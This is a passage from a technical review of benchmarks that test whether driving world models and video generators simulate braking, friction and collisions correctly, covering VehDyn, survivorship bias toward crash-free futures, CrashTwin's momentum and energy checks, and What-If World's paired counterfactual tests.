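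The models differ more clearly in dynamic consistency. DrivingWorld averages 0.718 over the four dynamic scores, which is 91.6% of the true video's 0.784. Cosmos 3 Nano reaches 83%, GEM reaches 81%, and no other model exceeds 78%. CogVideoX stays within the friction limit most often, but it frequently responds in the wrong direction when conditions change. Epona has the best trend score and the second-best direction score, but its cars exceed the friction limit in most frames.

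Rankings also vary with the manoeuvre. Epona ranks second in emergency braking but eleventh in both left and right lane changes. LTX-Video 2.5 ranks sixth in emergency braking, first in left lane changes and second in right lane changes.

DrivingWorld, the model with the best dynamics, ranks ninth of twelve for visual quality, and GEM, fourth on VehDyn, ranks eleventh. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.39 between the visual and VehDyn rankings, but the ranks in their table give only about 0.06, which is practically no relation. The correlation is also weak, at about 0.19, among the eight models that receive only text, so the mismatch is not just a difference between driving models and general ones.

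The friction score may partly reflect how many frames a model generates. Epona produced 31 frames for the five-second clip, Vista 51, most others about 80, and DrivingWorld and Cosmos-Dreams 151. Wang and colleagues resampled all videos to cover the same five seconds. With 31 frames, a car at 108 km/h moves 5 m between frames, which makes patches harder to track and can create false jumps in acceleration. Across the twelve models, frame count and friction score have a rank correlation of about 0.86. A correlation across twelve models doesn't prove that frame count causes the difference, but a tester could check by reducing the true video to 31 frames and scoring it again.

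### What further training changed

Further training on the VehDyn clips raised Cosmos 3 Nano's overall score from 2.307 to 2.402, mostly through dynamic consistency, which rose from 0.581 to 0.650. The trend score improved most, from 0.543 to 0.746, while the friction score fell slightly, from 0.601 to 0.591. The trained model therefore reacts better to changed conditions but does not stay within the limits of grip more often.

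The gain was also uneven. The average displacement error (ADE) fell from 2.24 m to 0.88 m in emergency braking but rose from 3.01 m to 3.67 m in left lane changes.

Wang and colleagues split the data by episode, and each configuration has ten episodes. A test clip can therefore show the same car at the same speed on the same road as a training clip. The improvement applies to these conditions, but it doesn't show that the model would simulate braking correctly on a surface absent from its training data.

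### When the true video fails

The true videos should pass every test, because CarSim calculated their motion, but they score 0.90 for friction and 0.72 for direction. These shortfalls reflect the benchmark's own measurement error. In 10% of the frames, the recovered acceleration exceeds the friction limit. An error in scale would be enough to cause this. If the recovered distances are 11% too large, a car braking exactly at the limit on wet asphalt appears to exceed it, even with the tolerance.

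The direction score is lower because many true differences are smaller than the measurement errors. Wang and colleagues include a pair if the true difference is more than 5% of the standard deviation. For peak pitch, that threshold is 0.06°, while the error of the recovered pitch in the true videos is about 2.5°, so the recovered sign is probably close to random for many such pairs.

Some models score better than the true video. Ten of the twelve have a smaller pitch error, eleven have a smaller yaw error, and nine have a higher trend score in emergency braking. No model can be more faithful to CarSim than CarSim's own output. The odometry may make smaller errors when a generated car barely pitches. Wang and colleagues attribute DrivingWorld's lead over the true video in kinematics to the measurement, and the same caution applies to these results.

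Dividing a model's score by the true video's score, as in the 91.6% figure, also makes weak models look better than they are, because guessing the direction already scores 0.50. LTX-Video's 0.56 is 78% of the true video's 0.72, but it is only 28% of the way from the guessing score to the true video's score. DrivingWorld is 94% of the way and Cosmos 3 Nano 66%.

The benchmark's model scores correlate closely with people's (0.86), but this agreement cannot settle such small differences because people judged the clips by eye. The 50 raters, all with driving licences, saw each generated clip next to the real one and, for dynamics, also saw a matched pair with one changed condition.

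### Physics that comes from the input

The driving models' lead may also come from their inputs. Vista and GEM receive the true path of the car, and DrivingWorld and Epona receive its pose at every step. A path that ends after 23 m on wet stone already contains the correct stopping distance, so a model that follows it will show the right response to friction even if it has not learned that cars take longer to stop on wet stone. The four driving models take four of the top five places on both direction and trend, as one would expect if the input supplied part of the answer. They have no such lead on friction, however, and Epona's poor lane changes show that a model can receive the right motion and still fail to reproduce it.

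The other models also receive information about the true clip, through captions that a vision-language model wrote from it. That model was instructed to describe how far the manoeuvre goes and how strongly the car's body pitches, so a caption may state, for instance, that the car stops before the clip ends. A caption gives less information than a path in metres, so Cosmos 3 Nano's second place is better evidence of learned dynamics than DrivingWorld's first.

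*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models with and without the true path as input to measure how much it contributes. The researchers used the same software to recover the paths from the generated and real videos, so that errors common to both would partly cancel. The table shows the average displacement error (ADE) on nuScenes in metres. Without the path, each model generated three videos per scene, and only the one closest to the real path counted.

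| Model | Without the true path | With the true path |
|---|---|---|
| DrivingDojo | 11.43 | 3.81 |
| Vista | 8.70 | 6.65 |
| GEM | 7.03 | 5.55 |
| BirdDreams | 3.91 | 3.42 |

DrivingDojo's error falls by two thirds when it receives the path, but BirdDreams's error falls by only an eighth. The path probably helps more than this, because the models without it had three attempts. The left column is not a pure test of physics either, because a physically possible future can differ from the recording.

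*CtrlWAM* (2026) separates these questions for a model that can predict a path together with the video. One score compares the video with the predicted path, another compares that path with the recording, and a third compares the video with a path that the tester supplied. A model can therefore score well on following commands and badly on forecasting.

For crashes, Chen and colleagues went further and excluded generators such as Ctrl-Crash from their benchmark, because these models receive boxes that already determine the course of the collision.

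VehDyn's data would allow a stricter test, because the recordings contain the throttle, brake and steering commands for every frame. If a driving model received these commands and the road surface but no path, it would have to predict the stopping distance itself.

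## What happens when vehicles are about to collide?

VehDyn tests how a single vehicle brakes and steers, whereas a collision involves at least two road users. A world model can get a collision wrong by leaving out a crash that its inputs make unavoidable or by showing a crash that breaks the laws of mechanics. Researchers have built separate tests for the two errors.

### Half a second before the crash

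Whether anyone can still prevent a crash depends on how much time is left. Suppose the ego vehicle keeps to a fixed path, so only the other driver can avoid the collision. On dry asphalt, a car can brake at about 7.8 m/s². Two seconds of full braking can leave it up to 15.6 m behind where it would otherwise have been, which is enough to avoid many crashes. After half a second, the difference is ½ · 7.8 · 0.5² ≈ 1 m, which helps only if the cars were about to clip each other's corners. A real driver also needs time to react, which leaves less time to brake.

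*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a November 2026 study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tests world models just before a collision. The researchers took 100 dashcam videos in which the ego vehicle crashes from MM-AU, a collection of real accident footage, and started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before each collision. Vista, GEM and the researchers' own model each received the camera image at the starting point and the path the ego vehicle actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. Annotators who did not know which model had made a video recorded whether it contained a collision.

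A good model need not always show a crash when the video starts two seconds before impact, because the vehicles could still avoid it. Nearly every video that starts half a second before impact should show one. Vista showed the collision in 9% of the scenes, GEM in 12%, and the new model in 86%. With 100 scenes, the 95% confidence intervals are about 5–16% for Vista and 78–92% for the new model, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

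The annotators also sorted the videos without a crash by how the crash was avoided. For both Vista and GEM, the ego vehicle most often left the path it was given, for example by stopping early. Another common pattern was that the other vehicle moved in step with the ego vehicle, so the gap never closed, or the scene froze. These two patterns account for almost two thirds of the scenes. In the remaining videos without a crash, the other road user changed speed or direction, or disappeared. In one recorded crash, a van crosses in front of the ego vehicle. The van vanished in Vista's video, and the ego vehicle stopped in GEM's. In a recorded rear-end collision, the car in front kept pace in Vista's video and accelerated away in GEM's.

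### Why a safe ending is the likeliest continuation

The researchers attribute these escapes to survivorship bias. Ordinary driving datasets contain almost no crashes, because crashes are rare and the drivers who record the data resolve most conflicts early. When a dangerous moment does appear, it nearly always ends safely.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a fraction *q* of all dangerous starts of a certain kind end in a crash, and a crash is only *k* times as likely as a safe ending to enter the dataset. The share of crashes among such starts in the data is then

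$$q_{\text{data}} = \frac{kq}{kq + (1-q)}$$

With *q* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.01, the share is 0.4%. Training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data, so a model that fits this dataset perfectly will show a crash in 0.4% of cases, although the true figure is 30%. Collecting more footage in the same way does not help, because *k* stays the same.

The path in the test leads into the van, but vehicles stay apart in nearly every training clip. A model cannot follow the path and also keep the vehicles apart, and Vista and GEM usually departed from the path. The same conflict may explain why the oncoming car swerves to avoid the ego vehicle in the GAIA-1 clip.

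Realism scores would hardly reveal a bias against showing crashes. If the comparison footage also consists of safe drives, a model that removes every crash matches it better than one that shows crashes when they should happen.

### Adding real crashes to the training data

To correct the bias, the researchers trained their model on 7,700 clips from nuScenes and 7,939 from MM-AU, of which 6,194 show crashes. They repeated the rare clips with turns, and with these repeats, crashes made up 41% of the training samples. They also changed the training objective. The usual objective weights every part of the picture equally, so the background outweighs a car that fills a small part of the frame. The new one gives extra weight to the areas inside boxes drawn around other road users. The model can also take these boxes as input, but the researchers randomly withheld them during training so that it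 would learn to predict other road users' motion without them.

Training on so many crashes might make a model generate them where none should occur. On 50 uneventful clips from MM-AU, the new model generated a false collision in four (8%), while Vista and GEM each did so in one (2%). These counts are too small to measure the difference well. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model exceeded 1%. Even low rates add up in a long simulation, because each video lasts about four seconds and a one-minute drive needs about 15 of them. If each video had an independent 8% chance of a false collision, about 70% of one-minute drives would contain at least one. At 1%, about 14% would.

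The 86% also needs a qualification, because the path itself may reveal the crash. The new model receives the path as four points, at frames 5, 10, 15 and 20. Gosselin, Luo and colleagues (2025) prepared the MM-AU clips for *Ctrl-Crash* at six frames a second, so in the runs that start half a second before the collision, all four points come after it. If the impact stopped the ego vehicle or pushed it sideways, the path shows a trace of that, although the researchers' smoothing blurs it. A model trained on thousands of crashes could have learned to recognise such paths.

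A field trial avoids this problem. The researchers drove a van at about 2–4 m/s towards a place where a pedestrian dummy on a cart crossed the road. The world models generated two futures from each of 60 camera images, one in which the van drove on and one in which it braked. A fixed formula then chose between them based on distance to other road users, progress and comfort. A choice counted as correct if it matched what the human driver had done.

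Before the dummy started to cross, Vista's predicted futures led to the right choice in all 30 images and the new model's in 27. Once it was crossing, Vista's led to the right choice in 9 of 30 images and the new model's in all 30. Vista often predicted that the dummy would stay at a constant distance, which made driving on look safe. The path for driving on was not taken from a crash, so the new model must have relied on the image. This result is more impressive because Gosselin and colleagues had removed scenes with visible people from the crash footage. But the 60 images come from only six approaches, and images from the same approach resemble each other.

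The researchers also tested how well each model's predicted futures helped choose between two planners' paths in 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths for safety, progress and comfort. In each scene, one path succeeded and the other failed. On a scale from 0 to 100, always choosing the better path would average 95.9. Choosing with Vista's predictions averaged 63.7, and choosing with the new model's averaged 78.3. Since every failed path scored below 20, these averages mean that Vista led to the better path in about 58–66% of the scenes and the new model in about 77–82%.

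These experiments do not show which change helped. The new model differs from Vista and GEM in its training footage, its objective and other details. The researchers tested the objective separately, but only for how well cars follow their boxes. The natural way to test the effect of the crash videos would be to train the same model without them.

### Earlier evidence of the same bias

Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) made that kind of comparison in *ReSim*. They argued that world models trained only on competent human driving generate false futures when given a dangerous action. To address this, they added 88,000 simulated clips from CARLA to about 4 million clips of web video and 85,000 clips of recorded drives. In some of the CARLA clips, the car chose its steering and speed at random and so made mistakes that human drivers rarely make.

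They then trained the model with and without the simulated clips and tested both versions on Waymo recordings that neither had seen. They measured how far the path in the generated video differed from the ordinary path it was supposed to follow. The error was 1.18 without the simulated clips and 0.86 with them. Real video scored 0.58, which is the measurement floor, so the simulated clips removed about half of the error above that floor. Vista scored 1.89.

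Yang and colleagues also used their model to choose between two planners in 300 NAVSIM scenes where only one succeeded. A second network, trained on CARLA's penalties for collisions and other faults, rated each generated future. The chosen paths scored 74.1 with the simulated clips and 69.7 without them. With Vista, which is biased towards safe endings, they scored 59.2, below the 66.8 from averaging the two planners' paths without a world model.

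Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) named the problem "optimistic bias" in *AD-R1*. In their examples, a pedestrian in the ego vehicle's path vanishes, and grass turns into asphalt when the vehicle leaves the road. Their world model predicts a three-dimensional grid instead of video. Each cell is a 40 cm cube with a label such as road, car or building.

Yan and colleagues created crashes by editing safe nuScenes drives. They replaced the ego vehicle's path with one that bends off the road, into a building or into another road user, then recalculated the grid as it would appear from the new path. They made 1,800 clips for training and 450 for testing. The supplement to the conference version, *AD-R1* (2026), defines the main score, which covers only the space around the ego vehicle's path. The score is the number of cells occupied in both the prediction and the reference, divided by the number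 occupied in at least one, so it falls if the model removes an obstacle.

Two world models trained on safe drives, DOME and I²-World, scored 14.2% and 21.4%. The new model, which builds on I²-World, scored 45.9%. On a similar score for other road users, which falls when they vanish, DOME got 8.8%, I²-World 14.2% and the new model 25.1%. Even the best values are low, partly because the cells are coarse. If a model places a pedestrian two cells wide one cell to the side, the score for that pedestrian is only a third.

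Yan and colleagues showed the harm by using world models to train a driving policy. The policy proposed paths, the world model predicted the outcomes, and a formula rewarded safe ones. The original policy scored 88.1 on NAVSIM. Training with I²-World lowered the score to 85.3, presumably because the policy was wrongly rewarded for dangerous paths. With a world model that had learned from the edited crashes, the score rose to 89.1, and further improvements brought it to 89.8.

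The policy scored 89.8 when edited crash clips made up 20% of the training mix, but only 87.4 when they made up 50%. The world model was slightly better at predicting obstacles in the ego vehicle's path (46.1%) but worse at predicting the whole scene. The supplement attributes the worse whole-scene prediction to the simplified physics of the edited clips.

In an edited clip, the other road users move exactly as they did in the recording, even after the ego vehicle reaches them, so the ego vehicle overlaps with the pedestrian or wall it hits. This is enough to mark a path as a collision for a driving policy, since the formula penalises any overlap. But the model does not learn from these clips how a car slows, turns or bounces off after an impact.

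### Recovering the motion of a crash

How vehicles move after a collision depends on momentum, impulse and mass, which video generators overlook, according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *AccidentSim*. Their method takes speeds, angles and masses from accident reports, simulates the motion after impact and trains a language model on the results. For each new video, the language model predicts this motion, and the method builds the images around that prediction.

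Chen and colleagues measure how well video generators do without such help. Their benchmark, CrashTwin, has about 25,000 simulated crashes and 12,000 real ones from online videos. The simulated crashes, made in CARLA, follow seven common types of intersection crash at approach speeds of 25 to 50 km/h. The camera is in a third vehicle behind the two that collide, because a crash filmed from one of the colliding cars shows too little of the motion. The test uses 300 simulated and 44 real crashes that the models did not train on. A generator receives the first frame and a description of the impact.

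Before anyone can test for physics, software has to turn flat video from an unknown camera into positions in metres:

1. Simulator records or human annotators identify the two vehicles in the first frame.
2. A detector estimates a 3D box around each vehicle in every frame. Its tracks often break in a crash, so a second network, which outlines objects throughout a video, helps to join the pieces.
3. A depth network corrects the distance of each box from the camera.
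4. Visual odometry estimates the camera's own motion, and the software removes it from the vehicles' paths.
5. A Kalman filter, which weighs each measurement against the assumption of constant speed, smooths the paths.

Together, the steps reduced the average error in vehicle speed from 18.0 m/s with the detector alone to 4.1 m/s. The simulated vehicles approach at 7–14 m/s, so the remaining error is 30–60% of their speed.

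To find the moment of contact, the software then assigns each car a radius equal to half the diagonal of its box. It registers a contact when the distance between the two centres is at most 1.2 times the sum of the radii for three frames in a row. For two cars 4.5 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, the threshold is 6.1 m, so cars that pass each other in neighbouring lanes count as colliding. When a car at 10 m/s hits the side of a stationary one, their centres are about 3.2 m apart, and the software therefore registers the contact roughly 0.3 seconds too early.

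### Three conservation checks

During a collision, the forces between the vehicles are usually much greater than those from the road. For a fraction of a second, the total momentum of the two vehicles should therefore stay almost the same, as should their total angular momentum, which includes rotation. Their total kinetic energy cannot increase, and it normally falls because metal crumples. CrashTwin compares these totals over a quarter of a second before and after contact:

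$$J_p = \frac{\lVert \sum_i m_i v_i^{+} - \sum_i m_i v_i^{-} \rVert}{\sum_i m_i \lVert v_i^{-} \rVert}, \qquad J_H = \frac{\lVert H^{+} - H^{-} \rVert}{\lVert H^{-} \rVert + \varepsilon}, \qquad J_E = \max\left(0, \frac{E^{+} - E^{-}}{E^{-}}\right)$$

The signs − and + mark values before and after the impact. A vehicle has mass *m* and velocity *v*. *H* is the total angular momentum about the point of contact, *E* is the total kinetic energy, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Each result is a residual, the part of the change that violates the law, so a perfect result is 0. The masses come from the simulator or, for real crashes, from typical values for the vehicle type.

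Two 1,500 kg cars, one moving at 20 m/s and the other at rest, have a total momentum of 30,000 kg·m/s and a total kinetic energy of 300,000 J. The table shows how several videos would score on the residuals if the measurements were perfect and other forces were negligible.

| What the video shows | Speeds afterwards (m/s) | Momentum | Angular momentum | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cars crumple and move on together | 10 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
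| Both cars stop dead | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The moving car keeps its speed and the other shoots off equally fast | 20 and 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| An off-centre hit leaves neither car rotating | 10 and 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The moving car glides through the other | 20 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The moving car passes in the next lane | 20 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first video shows a proper impact. The kinetic energy falls to 150,000 J, which is acceptable because only an increase counts against the video.

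In the off-centre hit, suppose the contact point lies 0.5 m to the side of each car's centre, with the two centres on opposite sides. Before the impact, the moving car has an angular momentum of 1,500 · 20 · 0.5 = 15,000 kg·m²/s about that point. Afterwards, the two cars' forward motions contribute 7,500 and −7,500, which cancel. The original 15,000 should therefore appear as the cars' rotation, so a video in which both cars move on without rotating gets the full residual of 1.

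The car that passes through the other one gets a perfect score, even though this is physically impossible, because its motion doesn't change. The formulas use only the totals for both cars, so the score doesn't depend on which car has which speed. In a perfectly elastic collision, as between two billiard balls, the moving car would stop and the other would leave at 20 m/s, giving the same totals.

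None of CrashTwin's other measures reliably detects the gliding car either. One follows each pixel of a vehicle to the next frame and compares the colours, and another checks whether the vehicle's surface stretches or shrinks. A third checks whether a tracker keeps giving the vehicle the same label, and a fourth checks whether the vehicle's appearance drifts. All four may get worse when one car passes through another, but also when one car drives behind another. Chen and colleagues name the absence of penetration as a goal, but no formula in the benchmark measures whether two vehicles occupy the same space.

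The 3D boxes would allow such a test, much like the overlap penalty in *AD-R1*, but it would be noisy because the average error in the recovered paths is larger than the width of a car.

### Missing crashes and wrong ones

Chen and colleagues tested five open models on all 344 crashes and three commercial models on a subset of 116. The table shows five of the seven scores and includes Cosmos-Predict2-2B before and after further training on CrashTwin. Lower scores are better, except for stable identity.

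| Model | Pixel error | Stable identity | Momentum | Angular momentum | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyReel-1.3B | 0.023 | 0.666 | 0.957 | 0.963 | 0.946 |
| Wan 2.1-14B | 0.018 | 0.676 | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.786 |
| Wan 2.2-5B | 0.015 | 0.725 | 0.890 | 0.898 | 0.865 |
| Cosmos-Predict2-2B | 0.024 | 0.613 | 0.889 | 0.895 | 0.859 |
| The same after further training | 0.009 | 0.775 | 0.648 | 0.730 | 0.553 |
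| Cosmos-Predict2-14B | 0.012 | 0.674 | 0.683 | 0.763 | 0.605 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.010 | 0.723 | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.746 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 0.015 | 0.620 | 0.766 | 0.781 | 0.729 |
| Seedance V1 Pro | 0.017 | 0.601 | 0.773 | 0.784 | 0.721 |
| True video | 0.008 | 0.801 | 0.309 | 0.462 | 0.250 |

The row for Seedance V1 Pro may be a mistake, because all seven of its scores are identical to those another table in the paper gives for Hailuo 2.3 on simulated crashes alone.

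Chen and colleagues conclude that current models struggle to exchange momentum and energy correctly. The averages do not show this directly, because a video without a contact receives a fixed residual of 1.0 on all three checks. If *s* is the share of videos without a contact, the average is

$$\bar J = s \cdot 1 + (1-s)\,\bar J_{\text{contact}}$$

where J̄_contact is the average over the videos that do contain one. A high average can therefore come from badly wrong crashes, from missing ones or from both. The paper's tables do not report *s*.

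The energy scores suggest that the most common failure is a missing crash. Each video's energy residual lies between 0 and 1, and SkyReel's average is 0.946. If all the videos showed crashes, kinetic energy would have to almost double in nearly every one. It is more likely that most of its videos contain no contact.

A further experiment supports the same conclusion. In a real impact, the tyres also push against the road, which can change the total momentum. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted the greatest change that tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.8 could cause. For two 1,500 kg cars, that is about 5,900 kg·m/s in a quarter of a second, or a fifth of the momentum in the example above. The average momentum residual fell by only 0.117 for Cosmos-Predict2-14B and 0.013 for SkyReel, so Chen and colleagues infer that friction explains little of the violation. But the drop for SkyReel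 may also be small because the subtraction changes only videos with a contact, and few of SkyReel's videos have one.

A missing crash in CrashTwin is also a different failure from a missing crash in the Wisconsin test. One frame and a description do not determine the vehicles' speeds, so two cars could brake and stop in time without breaking any physical law. Such a video fails to follow the text, but if the cars stop well apart it gets 1.0 on all three checks, where lower is better. Two cars that stop instantly on impact do better, failing only the momentum check in the example above. If two cars pass within six metres of each other at constant speed, the software registers a contact and the video scores near 0. Reporting the share of videos with a contact, and the residuals for those videos alone, would separate these cases.

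### How much of the residual is measurement error

Even true videos score 0.309 for momentum. To find out why, Chen and colleagues calculated the residuals of simulated crashes twice, once from the simulator's exact records and once from the video. The momentum residual was 0.08 from the records and 0.27 from the video. The energy residual was exactly 0 from the records and 0.21 from the video, so the software measured energy gains that never happened.

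The uncertainty of an average momentum residual is about ±0.04, and the typical gap between two models is 0.10. The larger differences in the table are therefore real differences in score, but the gap between Veo 3.1 (0.774) and Hailuo 2.3 (0.766) is too small to be meaningful. The order of the five open models hardly changed when Chen and colleagues measured over three or seven frames on each side of the contact instead of five. Neither check shows whether a model scores better because its crashes are more physically consistent or because it generates more of them.

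### What further training changed

The same question applies to the benchmark's most encouraging result. Chen and colleagues trained Cosmos-Predict2-2B further on CrashTwin's training videos, with objectives that also reward smooth motion, rigid shapes and small momentum and energy residuals. This reduced the momentum residual from 0.889 to 0.648, closing 42% of the gap to the true videos. It closed 94% of the gap in pixel error and 86% of the gap in stable identity. Chen and colleagues conclude that smooth motion and stable identities are easier to learn than a correct exchange of momentum.

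However, the model may simply have learned to show the crash more often. If the videos with a contact conserved momentum as well as the true videos do, both before and after training, the averages would imply that 84% of the videos lacked a contact before training and 49% afterwards. This change alone would produce the whole improvement. It is consistent with the energy scores, which imply that at most 86% of the videos lacked a contact before training and at most 55% afterwards. At least one crash did improve, though. In the example that Chen and colleagues show, before training a van passes through another vehicle without pushing it aside, and afterwards it pushes the vehicle to the right.

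Among the simulated crashes, side impacts at right angles improved most, from 0.954 to 0.611. Head-on conflicts improved from 0.845 to 0.646 and glancing blows from 0.943 to 0.633. Glancing blows are hard to score because a small error in depth can turn light contact into a near miss.

### Do the residuals match what people see?

To compare the scores with human judgement, Chen and colleagues showed ten graduate students pairs of videos that started from the same scene and asked which seemed more physically reasonable. The students made about 1,000 choices. For each measure, Chen and colleagues counted how often the student chose the video with the better score. They report that the physical measures matched the students' choices more often than scores for visual quality did.

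As with VehDyn, such agreement does not confirm the size of the measured errors. Human judgments should also conflict with the residuals on some pairs. For example, a car that passes through another scores better on the conservation checks than a crash with a slightly wrong rebound, but most viewers would choose the crash.

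## Does the future change correctly when one cause is changed?

CrashTwin scores each crash separately, but a score for a single video cannot show whether a world model responds to its input. For example, an engineer might request a hard stop and get a video of a car stopping in 14 m on dry asphalt. The video is correct, but the model might have generated the same one for a request to brake gently.

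In a paired test, a model generates two videos from the same first frame, with one physical variable changed in the input. The two futures should diverge in the direction that physics predicts. VehDyn compares matched clips in this way for vehicle, friction and speed, using a simulator as the reference. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests six variables with real photographs and written prompts.

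### How What-If World builds and scores a pair

The benchmark has 319 pairs, 190 starting from nuScenes drives and 129 from DROID, a collection of recordings of robot arms handling objects. Each pair has one starting frame, taken just before the action begins, and two prompts that differ in one respect. In one pair, a grey van drives beside the ego car at the same speed. The ego car accelerates aggressively in one prompt and brakes hard in the other. Neither prompt specifies which vehicle ends up ahead, so the model has to predict this.

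Each pair changes the grip of a surface, the material or medium (such as rain), an obstacle, or the position, force or timing of an action. The scoring uses four criteria:

- **Adherence:** each video shows the requested action, and the two actions differ visibly in the requested direction.
- **Physics:** nothing in either video teleports or changes shape. The two videos match until the changed variable takes effect and then separate plausibly.
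- **Environment:** the background, the camera and uninvolved objects stay stable within each video and are the same in both.
- **Outcome:** the two videos reach different end states, and the difference has the direction physics predicts.

The first three criteria are scored separately for single videos and for pairs, while the outcome is scored only for pairs. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers a yes-or-no question for each. On 421 samples that people had also labelled, it agreed with them on 82.3% of decisions, and people agreed with each other on 84.0%.

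As with the judge of WorldModelBench, agreement is easier to reach when most answers are the same. Only about 25% of pairs passed on outcome, so if people also pass about 25%, a judge that failed every pair would agree with them about 75% of the time on this criterion. The outcome score also checks only the direction of a difference, so a car that stops in 14 m on dry asphalt and 20 m on ice could pass, although the true distance on ice is 57 m.

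### What the nine models did

Cai and colleagues tested four open models and five commercial ones. The table shows the percentage of videos or pairs that passed. The paired average combines all four criteria.

| Model | Physics, single videos | Physics, pairs | Outcome | Paired average | Paired average, driving only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 70.5 | 42.6 | 45.1 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Veo 3.1 | 69.7 | 40.1 | 44.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
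| Seedance 2.0 | 74.0 | 28.8 | 32.0 | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| Kling 3.0 | 65.5 | 23.8 | 21.0 | 38.6 | 40.9 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 (open) | 55.2 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 32.9 | 28.4 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 58.6 | 20.7 | 26.0 | 32.4 | 37.5 |
| Wan2.2 (open) | 52.0 | 14.1 | 17.2 | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (open) | 64.4 | 12.2 | 10.7 | 27.0 | 27.8 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 (open) | 42.5 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 29.9 |

The best paired average is 51.7%, and the four open models average 27.8%. These averages overstate how well the models respond to the changed cause, because a model can pass the environment criterion without responding at all. A model that generated the same video for both prompts would pass on environment and fail the other three criteria, for a score of 25%, which is barely below the open models' average. On outcome alone, the open models are right in 11% to 17% of pairs, and the best commercial model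 is right in 45%.

Scores are also low on the driving pairs alone, where the best average is 52.5% and the open models average 29.6%, so the robot-arm pairs do not explain the low scores. They do affect the ranking, since Cosmos-Predict2 is fifth overall but eighth on driving alone. However, none of the nine models is a driving world model, and all of them received their commands as text, so the results do not show how a model such as Vista responds to a changed path.

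### How many failures does a single video hide?

HunyuanVideo passes the physics check on 64.4% of single videos but only 12.2% of pairs. Cai and colleagues use the term "contrastive bottleneck" for this kind of gap, in which videos look right individually but do not differ from each other as they should.

Part of the gap arises because a pair can pass only when both of its videos are sound. If 64.4% of videos are sound, independently of each other, both will be sound in only 41% of pairs. The gap also comes from videos in which the requested action never happens. A car that keeps driving at a steady speed breaks no physical law, so its video passes the single-video physics check whatever the prompt requested. In one set of 30 overtaking pairs, all of HunyuanVideo's videos passed that check, but only 32% showed the requested action, and no pair passed on physics.

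A stricter comparison uses only the pairs in which both videos pass every single-video check, including adherence. Across all models, 314 of 2,871 pairs did. Of these, about 41 (13.1%) failed paired physics and about 26 (8.3%) had the wrong outcome. Paired physics failed 2,194 times over the whole benchmark, so only about 2% of the failures occurred in pairs that passed all the single-video checks. In the rest, at least one video had a visible fault or did not show the requested action.

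The 13.1% may be somewhat too low because the judge saw both videos and both prompts together and gave all its verdicts in one reply, so a missing difference between the videos may also have lowered the scores each video received on its own. Cai and colleagues rightly point out that the hidden failures are the most dangerous for planning. A planner comparing gentle with hard braking would receive two convincing futures and no sign that the model had failed to distinguish them.

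### Do the models respond only to what is visible?

How often the models get the outcome right depends strongly on which variable changes. The table shows these rates, averaged over the nine models. The last column covers only the driving pairs.

| Variable | Example on the road | Right outcome, all pairs | Right outcome, driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Gentle or hard braking | 40.4% | 51% |
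| Position | Keeping or closing the gap to the car in front | 30.9% | 32% |
| Material or medium | Clear weather or rain | 23.9% | 18% |
| Obstacle | Clear road or traffic cone | 15.5% | 24% |
| Timing | Accelerating before or after the car in front does | 15.3% | 13% |
| Surface friction | Dry or icy road | 14.2% | 15% |

Friction is no harder to simulate than force, so Cai and colleagues suggest that the models respond to visible features and not to hidden physical state. The models score lowest, at 7.4%, on pairs that change an object's mass, and a light object can look just like a heavy one.

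The detailed results fit this explanation only partly. The 40.4% for force combines scores of 75% for gentle and hard acceleration, 32% for gentle and hard braking, and 24% for a robot's pushes. The first frame shows none of these forces, yet the scores differ by a factor of three. The models also get only 24% of the traffic cone pairs right, even though the cone is plainly visible. The visible size of the effect may explain the scores better, since a car that accelerates hard soon looks very different from one that accelerates gently.

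In some pairs, the recorded frame showed a road that did not fit the second prompt, so the researchers edited the image to make the friction visible, for example by adding snow. In their published example, the model draws the snow correctly but misses its effect on the car, which brakes over nearly the same distance as on the dry road.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, directly compared visible and hidden causes. They built 50 simulated scenes with dominoes, seesaws and rolling balls, then changed one object at a time by deleting it, moving it, resizing it or changing its mass. A change in mass alone leaves the first frame identical. The simulator computed the true future with and without each change. In both the true pair of videos and the generated pair, the researchers marked the area where the change made motion appear or vanish. The score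 is the area marked in both pairs divided by the area marked in either, and a perfect score is 1.

Nine open video generators scored an average of 0.034 when an object was deleted, 0.036 when it moved, 0.033 when it changed size and 0.028 when only its mass changed. They did only slightly better on the visible changes than on the hidden change in mass. In one example, moving a domino should have interrupted the chain, but most of the later dominoes still fell in Wan2.2's video. These results weaken the visibility explanation but don't refute it, because scores this close to zero could hide a difference. A more direct test for driving would use two sets of pairs, one that gives the friction only in the text and one that also shows it in the image.

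### What repeated sampling would settle

Cai and colleagues generated one video per prompt. Because generation starts from random noise, part of the difference within a pair is chance.

Suppose a model generates videos in which a car at 15 m/s stops in 14 m on average when the friction coefficient is 0.8 and in 19 m when it is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 5 m in each case. With one video per prompt, the stop on the more slippery road will be longer in about 76% of pairs. If a second model has the same scatter but its stopping distances don't depend on friction, the order will be right in 50% of pairs. If the tester generates ten videos per prompt and compares the averages, the order will be right about 99% of the time for the first model and still half the time for the second.

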